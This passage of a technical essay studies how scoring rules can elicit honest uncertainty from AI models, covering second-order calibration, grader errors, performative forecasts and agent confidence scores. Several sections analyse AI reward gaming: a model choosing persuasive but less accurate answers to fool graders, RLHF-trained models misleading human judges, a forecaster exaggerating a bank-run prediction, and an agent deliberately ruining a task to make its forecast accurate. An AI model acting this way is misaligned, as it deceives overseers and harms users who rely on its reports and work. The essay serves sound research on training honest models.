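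| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

A model trained with λ = 10 needed 100,000 tosses to report as little ignorance as a model trained with λ = 0.1 reported after 1,000. With the log loss and λ = 1, a single penalty gives ordinary Bayesian updating from an even starting belief. This is a reasonable way to learn about one coin from many tosses, but the designer still chose the starting belief.

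Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended the negative result to a much wider class of losses. For outcomes from a finite list, their theorem covers any loss that meets one of two conditions:

- The loss changes almost continuously with the report, and a report loses less on an outcome exactly when its average probability for that outcome is higher.
- Some report loses less on an outcome than another report that gave it a higher average probability, and the losses on the remaining outcomes satisfy a further inequality.

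They acknowledge that these conditions don't cover every loss. The theorem, as printed in January 2023, is also too strong. It implies that no loss meeting either condition is even proper, but the Brier loss applied to m meets the first condition and is proper. The proof fails for this loss because it needs a belief whose average is below a certain bound, and here the bound is half that average. The averaging argument for the two coins needs none of these conditions and rules out every strictly proper score.

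The result assumes that the score depends only on the report and one outcome, and that the model maximises its expected score under its own second-order belief. Each way around it changes one of these assumptions.

### Ranges of probability

People often express ignorance as a range, as in "the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%". Theorists represent such a belief by a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that are not weighted by how likely each one is. Unlike an interval for a delay or a population, such a range can't later be checked against an observed value, because nobody observes the right probability.

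A model that believes only that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70% has no single expected score to maximise. Under the Brier score, the best report is 50% if the chance is 50%, and 70% if it is 70%. The model can rule out reporting 40%, which does worse than 50% at every probability in that range, but its belief gives it no reason to prefer any particular number within the range.

Letting the model report the range itself doesn't solve the problem. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) call a score for ranges proper if the honest range does at least as well as any other report at every probability in the range. Their impossibility proof starts by comparing the widest possible range, "0% to 100%", with an exact report. Take "exactly 60%", when the chance of rain is 60%:

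- A model that believes the range must do at least as well by reporting the range, since 60% is in it.
- A model that believes exactly 60% must do at least as well by reporting exactly 60%.

The two reports must therefore have the same expected score at 60%, so the score cannot be strictly proper.

The same comparison works at every other probability, because "0% to 100%" contains them all. An honest report of any exact probability must have the same expected score as "0% to 100%". Plotted against the probability of rain, the expected score of that range is a straight line, as it is for any fixed report. But under a strictly proper score for exact probabilities, the expected score of honest reports is a curve with no straight stretches. A score that is proper for ranges therefore cannot be strictly proper for exact probabilities. Singh and colleagues then extend the comparison to narrower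 ranges and conclude that a score that is proper for ranges must be the same for every report.

They also summarise earlier results about continuous scores for ranges. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that such a score must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some ranges. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler pointed out that this trade-off can reward false precision. Miriam Schoenfield showed in 2017 that any continuous score either becomes trivial or fails on calibration in natural decision problems.

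The theorems don't prove that reporting a range is irrational. Suppose one coin has landed heads on 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and another, of unknown make, has never been tossed. Reporting 50% for both hides the difference in evidence, and any exact number for the second coin may seem arbitrary. Someone who thinks thin evidence calls for a range can accept the theorems and conclude that rationality requires more than a good score. According to Singh and colleagues, Jason Konek and others see the lack of a suitable score for ranges as inherent to imprecision. An opponent can reply that second-order beliefs already describe the difference between the coins and still give one probability for the next toss.

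This dispute matters less for training. Even if ranges are rational, a model won't learn to report them honestly from a score that doesn't reward honesty.

### Two outcomes per question

Tossing each coin twice separates them. The fair coin's two tosses agree half the time, and the trick coin's always agree. If the model reports the chance that the tosses agree, its expected Brier losses are:

| Reported chance of agreement | Fair coin | Trick coin |
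|---|---|---|
| 50% | **0.25** | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.50 | **0** |

The averaging argument no longer makes the coins equivalent, because the chance of two heads is the average of θ². This equals m² + v, where m is the chance of heads and v is the variance of the second-order belief. A designer who elicits both chances can therefore compute v by subtracting m² from the chance of two heads, which gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the trick coin.

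*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method. The model predicts one person's answer to a question, is given that answer, and then predicts a second person's independent answer to the same question. It is trained with the ordinary log loss on the pair. A model that already had the right probabilities would gain nothing from the first answer, so the amount by which its prediction changes measures its ignorance.

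Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y, and p(y | y) the probability it gives to y after seeing one person give that answer. The variance of its second-order belief about y is

p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y)).

For heads, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 with the fair coin and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 with the trick coin. Johnson and colleagues call a model *second-order calibrated* if, among questions it can't tell apart, the right probabilities have the averages, variances and covariances that it reports. They prove that second-order calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers.

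The method can also separate ignorance from variety in wording. Suppose someone asks about digit 5,641 of π, and the model gives the reply "That is 7" a probability of 4%. It may not know the digit, or it may know it and also know that there are many other ways to reply. If seeing an expert write "That is 7" raises the probability that a second expert writes the same thing to 40%, the model has learned something. For a calibrated model, a standard inequality then puts the chance that experts never give this reply at no more than

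1 − p(y)/p(y | y) = 1 − 0.04/0.4 = 90%.

If the probability stays at 4%, the bound is zero, and the reply is safe despite its low probability. Johnson and colleagues used such tests on artificial language and navigation tasks and reliably detected false statements and unsafe actions, although the training data contained none. On CIFAR-10H, a set of images that people labelled in different ways, their variance estimates were better calibrated than those of existing methods.

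Two labels reveal only the mean and variance of a second-order belief. Suppose one model thinks a coin's probability of heads is either 20% or 80%, with equal chances. Another puts 18% weight on 0%, 64% on 50% and 18% on 100%. Both beliefs have a mean of 50% and a variance of 0.09, and they assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of up to three tosses. They first differ at four tosses, where the chance of all heads is 20.6% under the first and 22.0% under the second.

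*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to any number of labels per input. Its example is a model that gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scans that receive this forecast may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not need one. One label per scan gives an even split in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree half the time on the ambiguous scans and never on the clear ones.

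With k labels per example, a designer can estimate the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ, and the estimated second-order belief approaches the true mixture at a rate of 1/√k. The method for correcting an existing model needs an amount of data that grows as the number of possible labels raised to the power k. With ten possible labels, that factor is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for sets of four. Pairs are enough for some purposes, such as estimating one measure of pure chance, the average of θ(1 − θ), which is the probability of heads followed by tails.

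The labels could come from several annotators, or from repeated samples of a large model that a smaller one is learning to imitate. The labels have to be independent. If the second annotator copies the first on 20% of fair-coin questions, the chance of two heads rises from 25% to 30%, and an honest model will appear to have a second-order variance of 0.05. If annotators share a mistake, they always agree, and the score elicits the model's belief about what annotators say rather than about the truth.

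### Checking reported ignorance

Two labels per case also make it possible to check a model that already states a mean m and a variance v. The average label should be m among cases with the same report, and the average product of the two labels should be m² + v. If a model describes a batch of trick coins as fair, the labels average 0.5, as reported, but their products average 0.5 instead of 0.25.

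Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, study how much data this check needs. Without smoothing, the estimated error may stay inaccurate however much data the designer collects, so they add a little random noise to the model's reports. The inaccuracy then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of label pairs, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Their procedure also corrects the reported means and variances, but the guarantee applies to the noisy reports, so the designer has to use those.

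Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a check that needs only one label per case. Among cases with the same second-order report, the outcome must occur as often as the report's average implies. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, because it can catch a model whose averages are wrong only when it reports a lot of ignorance. Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance, as a requirement that the average squared distance between the reported probabilities and the actual frequency equal the reported variance. But that distance always equals

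v + (m − frequency)²,

so the condition holds whenever the mean is right, whatever the value of v. A model that describes every fair coin as a trick coin passes this check. With two labels per coin, the same model would fail, because the product of the labels would average 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it implied.

### Facts and one-off events

Paired outcomes add no information when the question has one fixed answer. If someone looks up the year the bridge opened in a second reliable source, they find the same year again. The right probability that "1931" is correct is either 0 or 1, so θ² equals θ, and the chance that both sources confirm the answer is just m. The variance is then m(1 − m), which is 0.24 at a confidence of 60%, regardless of what the model knows about bridges. All the uncertainty is ignorance, so the confidence already measures it.

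Ignorance is harder to separate from chance when an event happens only once. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a health outcome occurs only once per patient. Chance may affect whether a patient recovers, but one outcome can't show how much. If a model can't tell a group of patients apart, their outcomes can't show whether each had a 50% chance of recovering or half were sure to recover and the other half sure not to.

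A user who asks how firm a 60% confidence is may want to know whether it would change after a quick search. One model might be at 60% because it has read two sources that disagree, and another because it has read nothing. A designer can test this by asking the model to forecast the squared change in its confidence, letting it search, asking for a new confidence, and scoring the forecast against the actual squared change. The new confidence should have its own proper score based on the right answer, and the forecast should not influence it. Otherwise, the model could make its forecast come true by not changing its confidence.

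### Randomising how the forecast will be used

Singh and colleagues keep one outcome per question and change how the forecaster evaluates a report. They introduce a decision-maker who needs a rule for turning a reported range of probabilities into an action. If the decision-maker announces a fixed rule, such as using the midpoint, the forecaster can calculate an expected score. But "40% to 60%" and "exactly 50%" then lead to the same action and the same score. They argue that such ties arise under any fixed rule that prefers one action to another whenever every probability in the range favours it. Ties therefore also arise under scores that Konek proposed in 2019, which combine the best and worst expected scores in a fixed proportion.

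Their solution is to choose the rule at random after the forecaster reports:

1. The decision-maker announces that it will draw a weight w evenly between 0 and 1.
2. The forecaster reports a range from a to b.
3. The decision-maker draws w and acts on the probability wa + (1 − w)b.
4. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster receives a fixed share of the decision-maker's payoff.

Suppose the forecaster's belief is 40% to 60%, and the decision-maker's payoff is minus the squared gap between the probability used and the outcome. The forecaster applies the same weight w to its own belief. When w is 1, it treats the chance of rain as 40%, so its best choice of a is 40%. When w is 0, it treats the chance as 60%, so its best choice of b is 60%. Only the honest range is best for every w. Reporting 50% alone lowers the payoff by 0.0033 on average.

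The incentive depends on the forecaster letting the draw determine what it treats as the chance of rain, even though w carries no information about the weather. Ordinary training instead averages the scores that the model actually receives. If it rains on half of the days that look alike to the model, "exactly 50%" has an expected loss of 0.25 and "40% to 60%" has one of 0.2533. The same 0.0033 now counts against the range, so a model that maximised its average reward would learn to report a single probability. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

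The mechanism could suit an expert who accepts this way of evaluating reports. If the range comes from identifiable sources, the designer has a simpler option. For example, if one weather station records rain on 40% of days and another on 60%, the model can report a probability for each station, and the designer can score each probability against that station's records.

### What "I don't know" can mean

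Whether the model should abstain depends only on its probability of being right, which is one half for both coins. If a correct call earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0.6, the model should abstain on both. If abstaining earns 0.4, it should call both. No score based on the next toss can strictly reward the model for saying "that's a matter of chance" about the fair coin and "I don't know which kind of coin this is" about the trick coin, even if the grader distinguishes the two replies perfectly.

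The replies do make claims that someone can check in other ways. Examining the coin shows whether it has two different sides. If the designer scores the model on the type of coin, a proper score elicits the probability the model gives to each type. A designer can also score a claim that a question has several acceptable answers, or that a particular missing fact would help the model answer the question.

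Bengs and colleagues observe that testing a second-order belief directly would require observed probabilities as data, and argue that "such data cannot exist even in principle". Nobody has such data for most real questions. But the designer of a simulation knows the probability it uses for each simulated coin, and can use a proper scoring rule to score the model's second-order belief against that probability. Experiments would be needed to show whether honesty learned on simulated coins carries over to questions about diseases or elections.

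### Asking language models for ranges

A designer can also ask a model for a range of probabilities. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) prompted models for the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible probability of each answer.

They first tested this on an artificial task in which they controlled chance and ignorance separately, and found that the ranges tracked ignorance rather than chance. GPT-5 mini saw examples of words encoded by a hidden rule, and had to infer the rule and encode a new word. They created chance by putting random lower-case letters in the examples, and ignorance by limiting the number of examples. With 80 examples, the uncertainty implied by an ordinary stated confidence rose as the letters became more random, while the measure based on ranges stayed nearly flat. When they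 fixed the randomness and added examples, the range measure fell along with the model's errors, but the ordinary measure stayed high.

The results on real questions were more mixed. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones on questions with a single correct answer, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

| Questions | GPT-5, confidence | GPT-5, range | Gemini 2.5 Pro, confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, range |
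|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| MAQA | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| AmbigQA | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Asking for ranges made almost no difference for GPT-5 and modestly improved results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yang and colleagues also built ranges from the lowest and highest probabilities in five separate runs. These ranges did better than a single confidence value on all three tests with GPT-5, but clearly worse on AmbigQA with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60 against 0.67).

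These figures depend only on how a measure ranks the answers. Halving the width of every range would not change the figures, so they can't show whether the ranges are the right size. Since each question had one correct answer, all the uncertainty was ignorance, and an ideal confidence score would already have expressed it. Gemini's improvement may therefore mean only that the new prompt elicited better information about which answers were right. For uncertainty about a question as a whole, the measure was one minus the sum of the lower probabilities, so the upper probabilities did not affect it.

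No score rewarded the models for honest ranges, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully verify their assumption that the models' statements are roughly rational. They could run a stricter test with the artificial task by encoding the same word twice with independent random letters, asking the model for the chance that the two versions match, and scoring its forecast with the Brier score.

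## What the model predicts when a grader decides the score

When a grader decides the score, a proper scoring rule elicits the model's probability that the grader will accept the answer, which can differ from its probability that the answer is right.

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, at random. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, its chance of acceptance is

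0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Under the Brier score, the model therefore does best to report 82%. It would do best to report 90% if its answer were certain to be right, and 10% if it were certain to be wrong.

What counts as a grader error depends on what the designer wants the model's confidence to mean. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that if the target is valid reasoning, a grader also errs when it accepts a correct answer reached through flawed steps.

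### Correcting for known error rates

Let a be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and b the share of right answers that it rejects. If these rates are the same for every answer, an answer with probability p of being right has a chance of acceptance of

v = a + (1 − a − b)p.

A designer who knows both rates can let the model report v and have a program solve for p. Alternatively, the designer can correct the score so that the model does best to report p itself. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start with any strictly proper score S and pay

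[(1 − a) S(r, 1) − b S(r, 0)] / (1 − a − b) if the grader accepts, and

[(1 − b) S(r, 0) − a S(r, 1)] / (1 − a − b) if it rejects.

Whether the answer is right or wrong, the corrected score equals, on average, the score a perfect grader would have given. If the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a report of 90% has a corrected Brier loss of −0.09 when the grader accepts the answer and 0.91 when it rejects it. If the report is honest, the grader accepts with probability 82%, and the expected loss is 0.09, the same as with a perfect grader.

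The correction makes individual scores noisier. It multiplies the gap between the scores for acceptance and rejection by 1/(1 − a − b), which is 1.25 when both error rates are 10% and 5 when both are 40%. If the rates add to 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts give no information about correctness and no correction is possible.

The quantity 1 − a − b also matters when a model is trained on right-or-wrong grading. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a noisy grader mostly just slows learning if this quantity is positive. If it is zero, more training doesn't improve the model, and if it is negative, more training makes the model worse. For a given value of the quantity, accepting wrong answers often did more damage than rejecting right ones.

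### Graders that a model can persuade

These corrections fail when the error rates depend on how the model writes. Suppose a model can give a plain answer or a less reliable one with a more convincing argument:

| | Chance of being right | Accepted if right | Accepted if wrong | Chance of acceptance | Expected RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 60% | 90% | 10% | 58% | 0.34 |
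| Persuasive answer | 40% | 95% | 60% | 74% | 0.55 |

Under RLCR, which adds a point to the Brier score when the grader accepts the answer, the model scores best by giving the persuasive answer and stating 74% confidence. Correcting for a 10% grader error rate increases the overconfidence, because it converts a 74% chance of acceptance into an 80% chance of being right. The model then scores best by stating 80% confidence in an answer that is right 40% of the time.

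Training can create this problem even if the error rates were accurate at the start. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on a reward based on human preferences, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct. Training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems.

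More data from the same grader will not reveal whether some of the answers it accepts are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) compares a world in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong. If the grader gives the same verdicts in both, the whole training record, including the model's parameters and gradients, has the same distribution. No program that sees only this record can tell the two worlds apart or guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer right answers.

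Several graders can reveal more than one grader can if their errors are independent. Liu and Chen show how to estimate the error rates in that case without any known answers. The designer measures how often one grader accepts, how often two both accept, and how often all three accept. These rates determine a, b and the share of right answers, as long as the designer knows whether most answers are right. But an argument that persuades one grader may well persuade the others too, and then their errors aren't independent.

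A more dependable remedy is to audit some answers with a slower and more reliable check. If the designer audits a random tenth of the answers and scores only those, the model again does best by reporting how likely each answer is to be true. The plain answer then scores 0.36 on average when audited, and the persuasive one 0.16. If the ordinary grader still scores the rest, the model does best by reporting a confidence of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 74%, or about 71%, in the persuasive answer. Moya and colleagues instead use audits to add a correction to ordinary training. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased right answers even when they audited only part of the output. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the incentive towards errors that the grader creates.

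### The latent-knowledge impossibility theorem

Audits need someone who can determine the truth. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers questions where nobody can, because the answer is *latent*, meaning that the developers can't observe it. It calls an answer honest if it is the most probable value according to the model's beliefs. This definition covers a single assertion such as "the code is correct" rather than a stated probability.

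In the paper's setting, an evaluator rewards the model for matching the evaluator's own best guess. The paper distinguishes random errors from *learnable* ones, where the model can tell from what it observes that the evaluator's most likely guess differs from the most likely truth. If the evaluator makes learnable errors in training, every model that maximises the reward is dishonest, because it predicts the evaluator's guess instead of the truth. Random errors can be harmless by this definition. With two possible answers and 10% errors in each direction, the more probable answer is still the one more likely to be accepted, although a model that is 90% confident in it would score best by stating 82%.

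Their main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no errors in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose engineers correctly label the simple programs used in training as working or broken but would miss subtle bugs in harder ones. A model that reports whether the code works and a model that predicts the engineers' opinion give the same answers throughout training, so they receive the same rewards. They differ only on the harder programs. If the training method selects models only by their training rewards, it may produce either one.

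The same argument applies to confidences. When the evaluator is always right, the probability that an answer is right equals the probability that the evaluator will accept it, so a proper score gives both models the same score. Friedl and colleagues explain the difference from the theory of proper scores differently. The theory assumes someone who wants the payment and receives it for each report, whereas a deployed chatbot usually receives no score, so its training has to produce honesty that persists without one. They also cite Heinrich's proof that no score elicits the mode of a continuous distribution, but it doesn't apply here because their variables are discrete.

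The theorem is narrower than the paper's abstract, which states that no training strategy based only on behaviour produces an honest model with certainty. The proof also needs the indifference premise, which a defender of ordinary training can reject. Real training starts from a particular model and finds some solutions much more easily than others, so it might reliably find the honest one. The defender can add that models often generalise as intended, even though a similar argument applies to almost anything they learn from examples, since some other rule always fits the same examples and differs elsewhere.

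This reply shows that honest generalisation is possible, but not that it is likely. A designer could test how likely it is by planting bugs that the usual evaluator misses and seeing which answer the model gives. Training on such cases would penalise models that imitate that evaluator, although a model might instead learn to predict a stronger evaluator. The theorem does not cover feedback based on a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction for research.

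The formal results also assume that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the model isn't mistaken about what it observes. The result on learnable errors further assumes that an answer affects only its own reward.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Public forecasts often influence the events they predict. John McCarthy assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules still assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes.

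Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without it. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run with probability r, readers react, and the chance of a run becomes

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

They treat a forecast as honest if it matches the chance that it produces, so that f(r) = r. Here this happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier losses show that none of these is the best report:

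| Forecast of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | **0.054** |

The model scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is inaccurate, and it makes a run far more likely than a forecast of 10% would.

A model can improve its expected score by exaggerating when its forecast influences the event. The Brier penalty for misstating a probability is the square of the error, so an error of 1 percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the expected loss. But the misstatement also shifts the event's probability in direct proportion, and a shift away from 50% lowers the expected loss by making the outcome easier to predict. For small enough misstatements, this reduction exceeds the penalty, unless the honest report is exactly 50% or the forecast has no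 influence at that point.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper score. For each score, some pattern of influence allows exactly one honest forecast, and that forecast isn't the best report. When the pattern of influence is drawn at random, under broad conditions, the best report is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

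If a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the report with the highest expected score stays close to the resulting probability. With two outcomes and the Brier score, if raising the forecast by 1 point changes the event's chance by at most 0.2 points, that report is off by at most 10 points. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random patterns of influence, the average Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

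For yes-or-no events, some proper scores bring the best report as close to honesty as the designer likes, but they must penalise the same error far more at some probabilities than at others. If the forecast moves the event's chance one-for-one and the designer tolerates an error of 0.01 on the same scale, one such score penalises a small misstatement about 130,000 times as heavily near two-thirds as near one-half. A model trained on it could neglect accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for a given strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome.

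Changing the training procedure works better than changing the score. The trainer can record the outcome probabilities that a forecast produces, hold them fixed while improving the forecast, and repeat. The model then gets no credit for influencing the outcome. In the bank example, a model that starts at 50% would move to 47.6% and eventually settle at 10%, while one that starts at 70% would move to 71.8% and settle at 90%. Both end up honest, but the starting point determines which of these two probabilities they help bring about. Reinforcement learning on published forecasts can reward influence, because it reinforces any report that scores well, even one that does so by changing the event.

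A designer can also remove a forecast's influence on the outcome by scoring forecasts that nobody acts on. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the model of a yes-or-no forecast and constructs a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation.

### Contests and leaderboards

When only the top scorer wins, a forecaster can gain by misreporting even if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. This exaggeration raises their expected loss under the Brier score from 0.16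 to 0.18, but a forecaster who only wants to win would still choose it.

Real contestants do this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. He modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honesty the only best strategy. Such a rule has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so at least two different reports must lead to the same results. They instead choose the winner by a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning rises in proportion to their own proper score minus the average score of the others. In the example, the first forecaster estimates a 50.5%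 chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

These numbers also show that the lottery barely favours the better forecaster. When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance of picking the best forecaster then approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Honest reporting remains a forecaster's best strategy as long as learning about one event wouldn't change their beliefs about the others.

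A leaderboard that ranks models by Brier score is also a contest if developers care mainly about first place. They could choose a version of a model that exaggerates, or submit several versions that lean in different directions and hope one gets lucky. The incentive is strongest when there are few questions or when their outcomes tend to be correlated, as election results do. On a test with thousands of unrelated questions, the expected penalty for exaggerating grows with the number of questions, while the effect of luck on the total score grows only with the square root of that number. Organisers can therefore reduce the incentive by using many unrelated questions and treating models with nearly equal scores as tied.

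### Confidence during long tasks

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to fix a program or place an order, and a user may want to know at each step whether to intervene. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, score the agent's stated chance of eventual success at every step. If F₁ to F_T are these reports and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, their Trajectory Proper Score is

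w₁S(F₁, Y) + w₂S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y),

where S is a strictly proper score and the weights are positive and fixed in advance. By default, earlier steps get more weight. For a three-step task the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

At each step, the honest report is the chance of success given everything the agent has seen so far. This report has the highest expected score at that step. Since each report affects only its own term in the sum, honesty at every step is the only policy that maximizes the expected total score. This holds even if the reports don't rise steadily, and even though they all concern the same outcome.

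A scoring rule loses this property if it combines the reports into one number before scoring. Suppose the chance of success is 50% at the first step, then becomes 70% or 30%. If the designer applies the Brier score to the average of the two reports, an honest agent is scored on 60% when the chance rises to 70%. It would do better to report 90% at the second step, which brings the average to 70%, the best number to be scored on. If the designer scores the lower of the two reports, the agent should report 100% at the first step, so that only the second report counts. Scoring only the last report gives the agent an incentive to report honestly at that step, but no incentive at earlier steps.

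Raghu and colleagues tested the score on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. On 201 customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench, the model's stated confidences were mostly between 90% and 100%. With the log score, they did far worse than reporting the average success rate for every task. Rescaling them to fit the actual outcomes improved the score by 5.67, but only to 0.008 above that baseline, so they contained almost no information about which tasks would succeed.

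Some tasks reach the step limit before anyone observes an outcome. If the grader counts these as failures, the agent scores best by reporting its chance of success within the limit. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of eventual success should report 40% if a third of the successes would come after the limit. That is the right target if the user needs the task done within the limit. If the user wants the chance of eventual success, the designer can estimate it by continuing many runs from the point where the task stopped, then weight the scores for success and failure by their estimated probabilities. This assumes that the stop reveals nothing more about the outcome, which would be false if a monitor stopped runs that seemed likely to fail.

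Leaving out unfinished tasks creates a different bias. On WebShop, a simulated online store, 163 runs finished and 145 reached the step limit. The unfinished runs were three times as long on average, which suggests their tasks were harder, but the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

The proof that the trajectory score is strictly proper takes the agent's actions as given. If training also uses the score to shape those actions, an agent can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable. If the agent is trained only on a Brier score at each step, its best strategy is to ruin the task at the start and report a 0% chance of success throughout, which is equivalent to deliberately giving a wrong answer.

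Adding 1 point for success, with weights that sum to 1, removes the agent's reason to ruin the task but not its preference for predictable plans. Suppose a task has ten equally weighted steps. One plan has a 60% chance of success and stays uncertain until the end, so it earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average. Another has a 55% chance of success, but its result becomes clear right after the first report, so it earns 0.55 − 0.1 × 0.2475, or about 0.53, on average. The agent should therefore choose the plan that is less likely to succeed.

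Reporting a low chance of success early on also weakens the agent's incentive to succeed later. Suppose the agent honestly reports a 10% chance of success for nine steps, then finds a fix that is certain to work. It scores 0.271 if it applies the fix and −0.009 if it lets the task fail. Applying the fix therefore raises its score by only 0.28 points instead of 1.

Some actions that reduce uncertainty also help the agent succeed, so a designer can't solve this by penalising all of them. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that agents can gather information by interacting with users and their environment. For example, asking a customer which of two orders to cancel makes success more predictable and more likely. A safer approach is to train the agent's actions only on whether the task succeeds, and use the trajectory score only to train its confidence reports. Raghu and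 colleagues used their score to evaluate agents, not to train them, so their experiments don't show how strongly training on it would push an agent towards predictable outcomes.

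## How the training algorithm can undo a sound score

The earlier sections worked out which reports have the highest expected score. Training leads to those reports only if the algorithm raises the model's expected score, and the widely used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't always do so. GRPO rescales the scores before using them, which can make a penalty of 9 points per error act like a penalty of 1, and can make a strictly proper score favour certainty.

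### What GRPO does to a score

For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses from the model, scores them and computes an *advantage* for each one:

(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. The algorithm then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. Larger advantages cause larger changes.

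Subtracting the group's average score does no harm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that with G responses per group, a response's score minus the group's average is on average (G − 1)/G times the response's true advantage, which is its expected score minus the model's average score. This factor is the same for every response and every question. But the standard deviation differs from group to group, so dividing by it changes how much each group counts.

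He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, work out what happens when a group contains only two different scores. Let d be the gap between them and ρ the share of responses with the higher one. These responses are (1 − ρ)d above the average, the others are ρd below it, and the standard deviation is d√(ρ(1 − ρ)). The advantages are therefore

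√((1 − ρ)/ρ) and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The gap d has cancelled out, so the size of the penalty no longer matters. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. The table shows two groups of eight responses, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty L for an error:

| Group | L | Advantage of a right answer | Of an abstention | Of a wrong answer |
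|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 abstentions, 2 wrong | 1 | – | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 6 abstentions, 2 wrong | 9 | – | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 right, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | 1 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 4 right, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | 9 | 0.65 | 0.42 | −1.72 |

In the second group, two thirds of the answers are right, so the model should answer at L = 1, where the abstention threshold is 0.5, and abstain at L = 9, where the threshold is 0.9. The advantages have the correct signs in both cases because the group contains all three outcomes.

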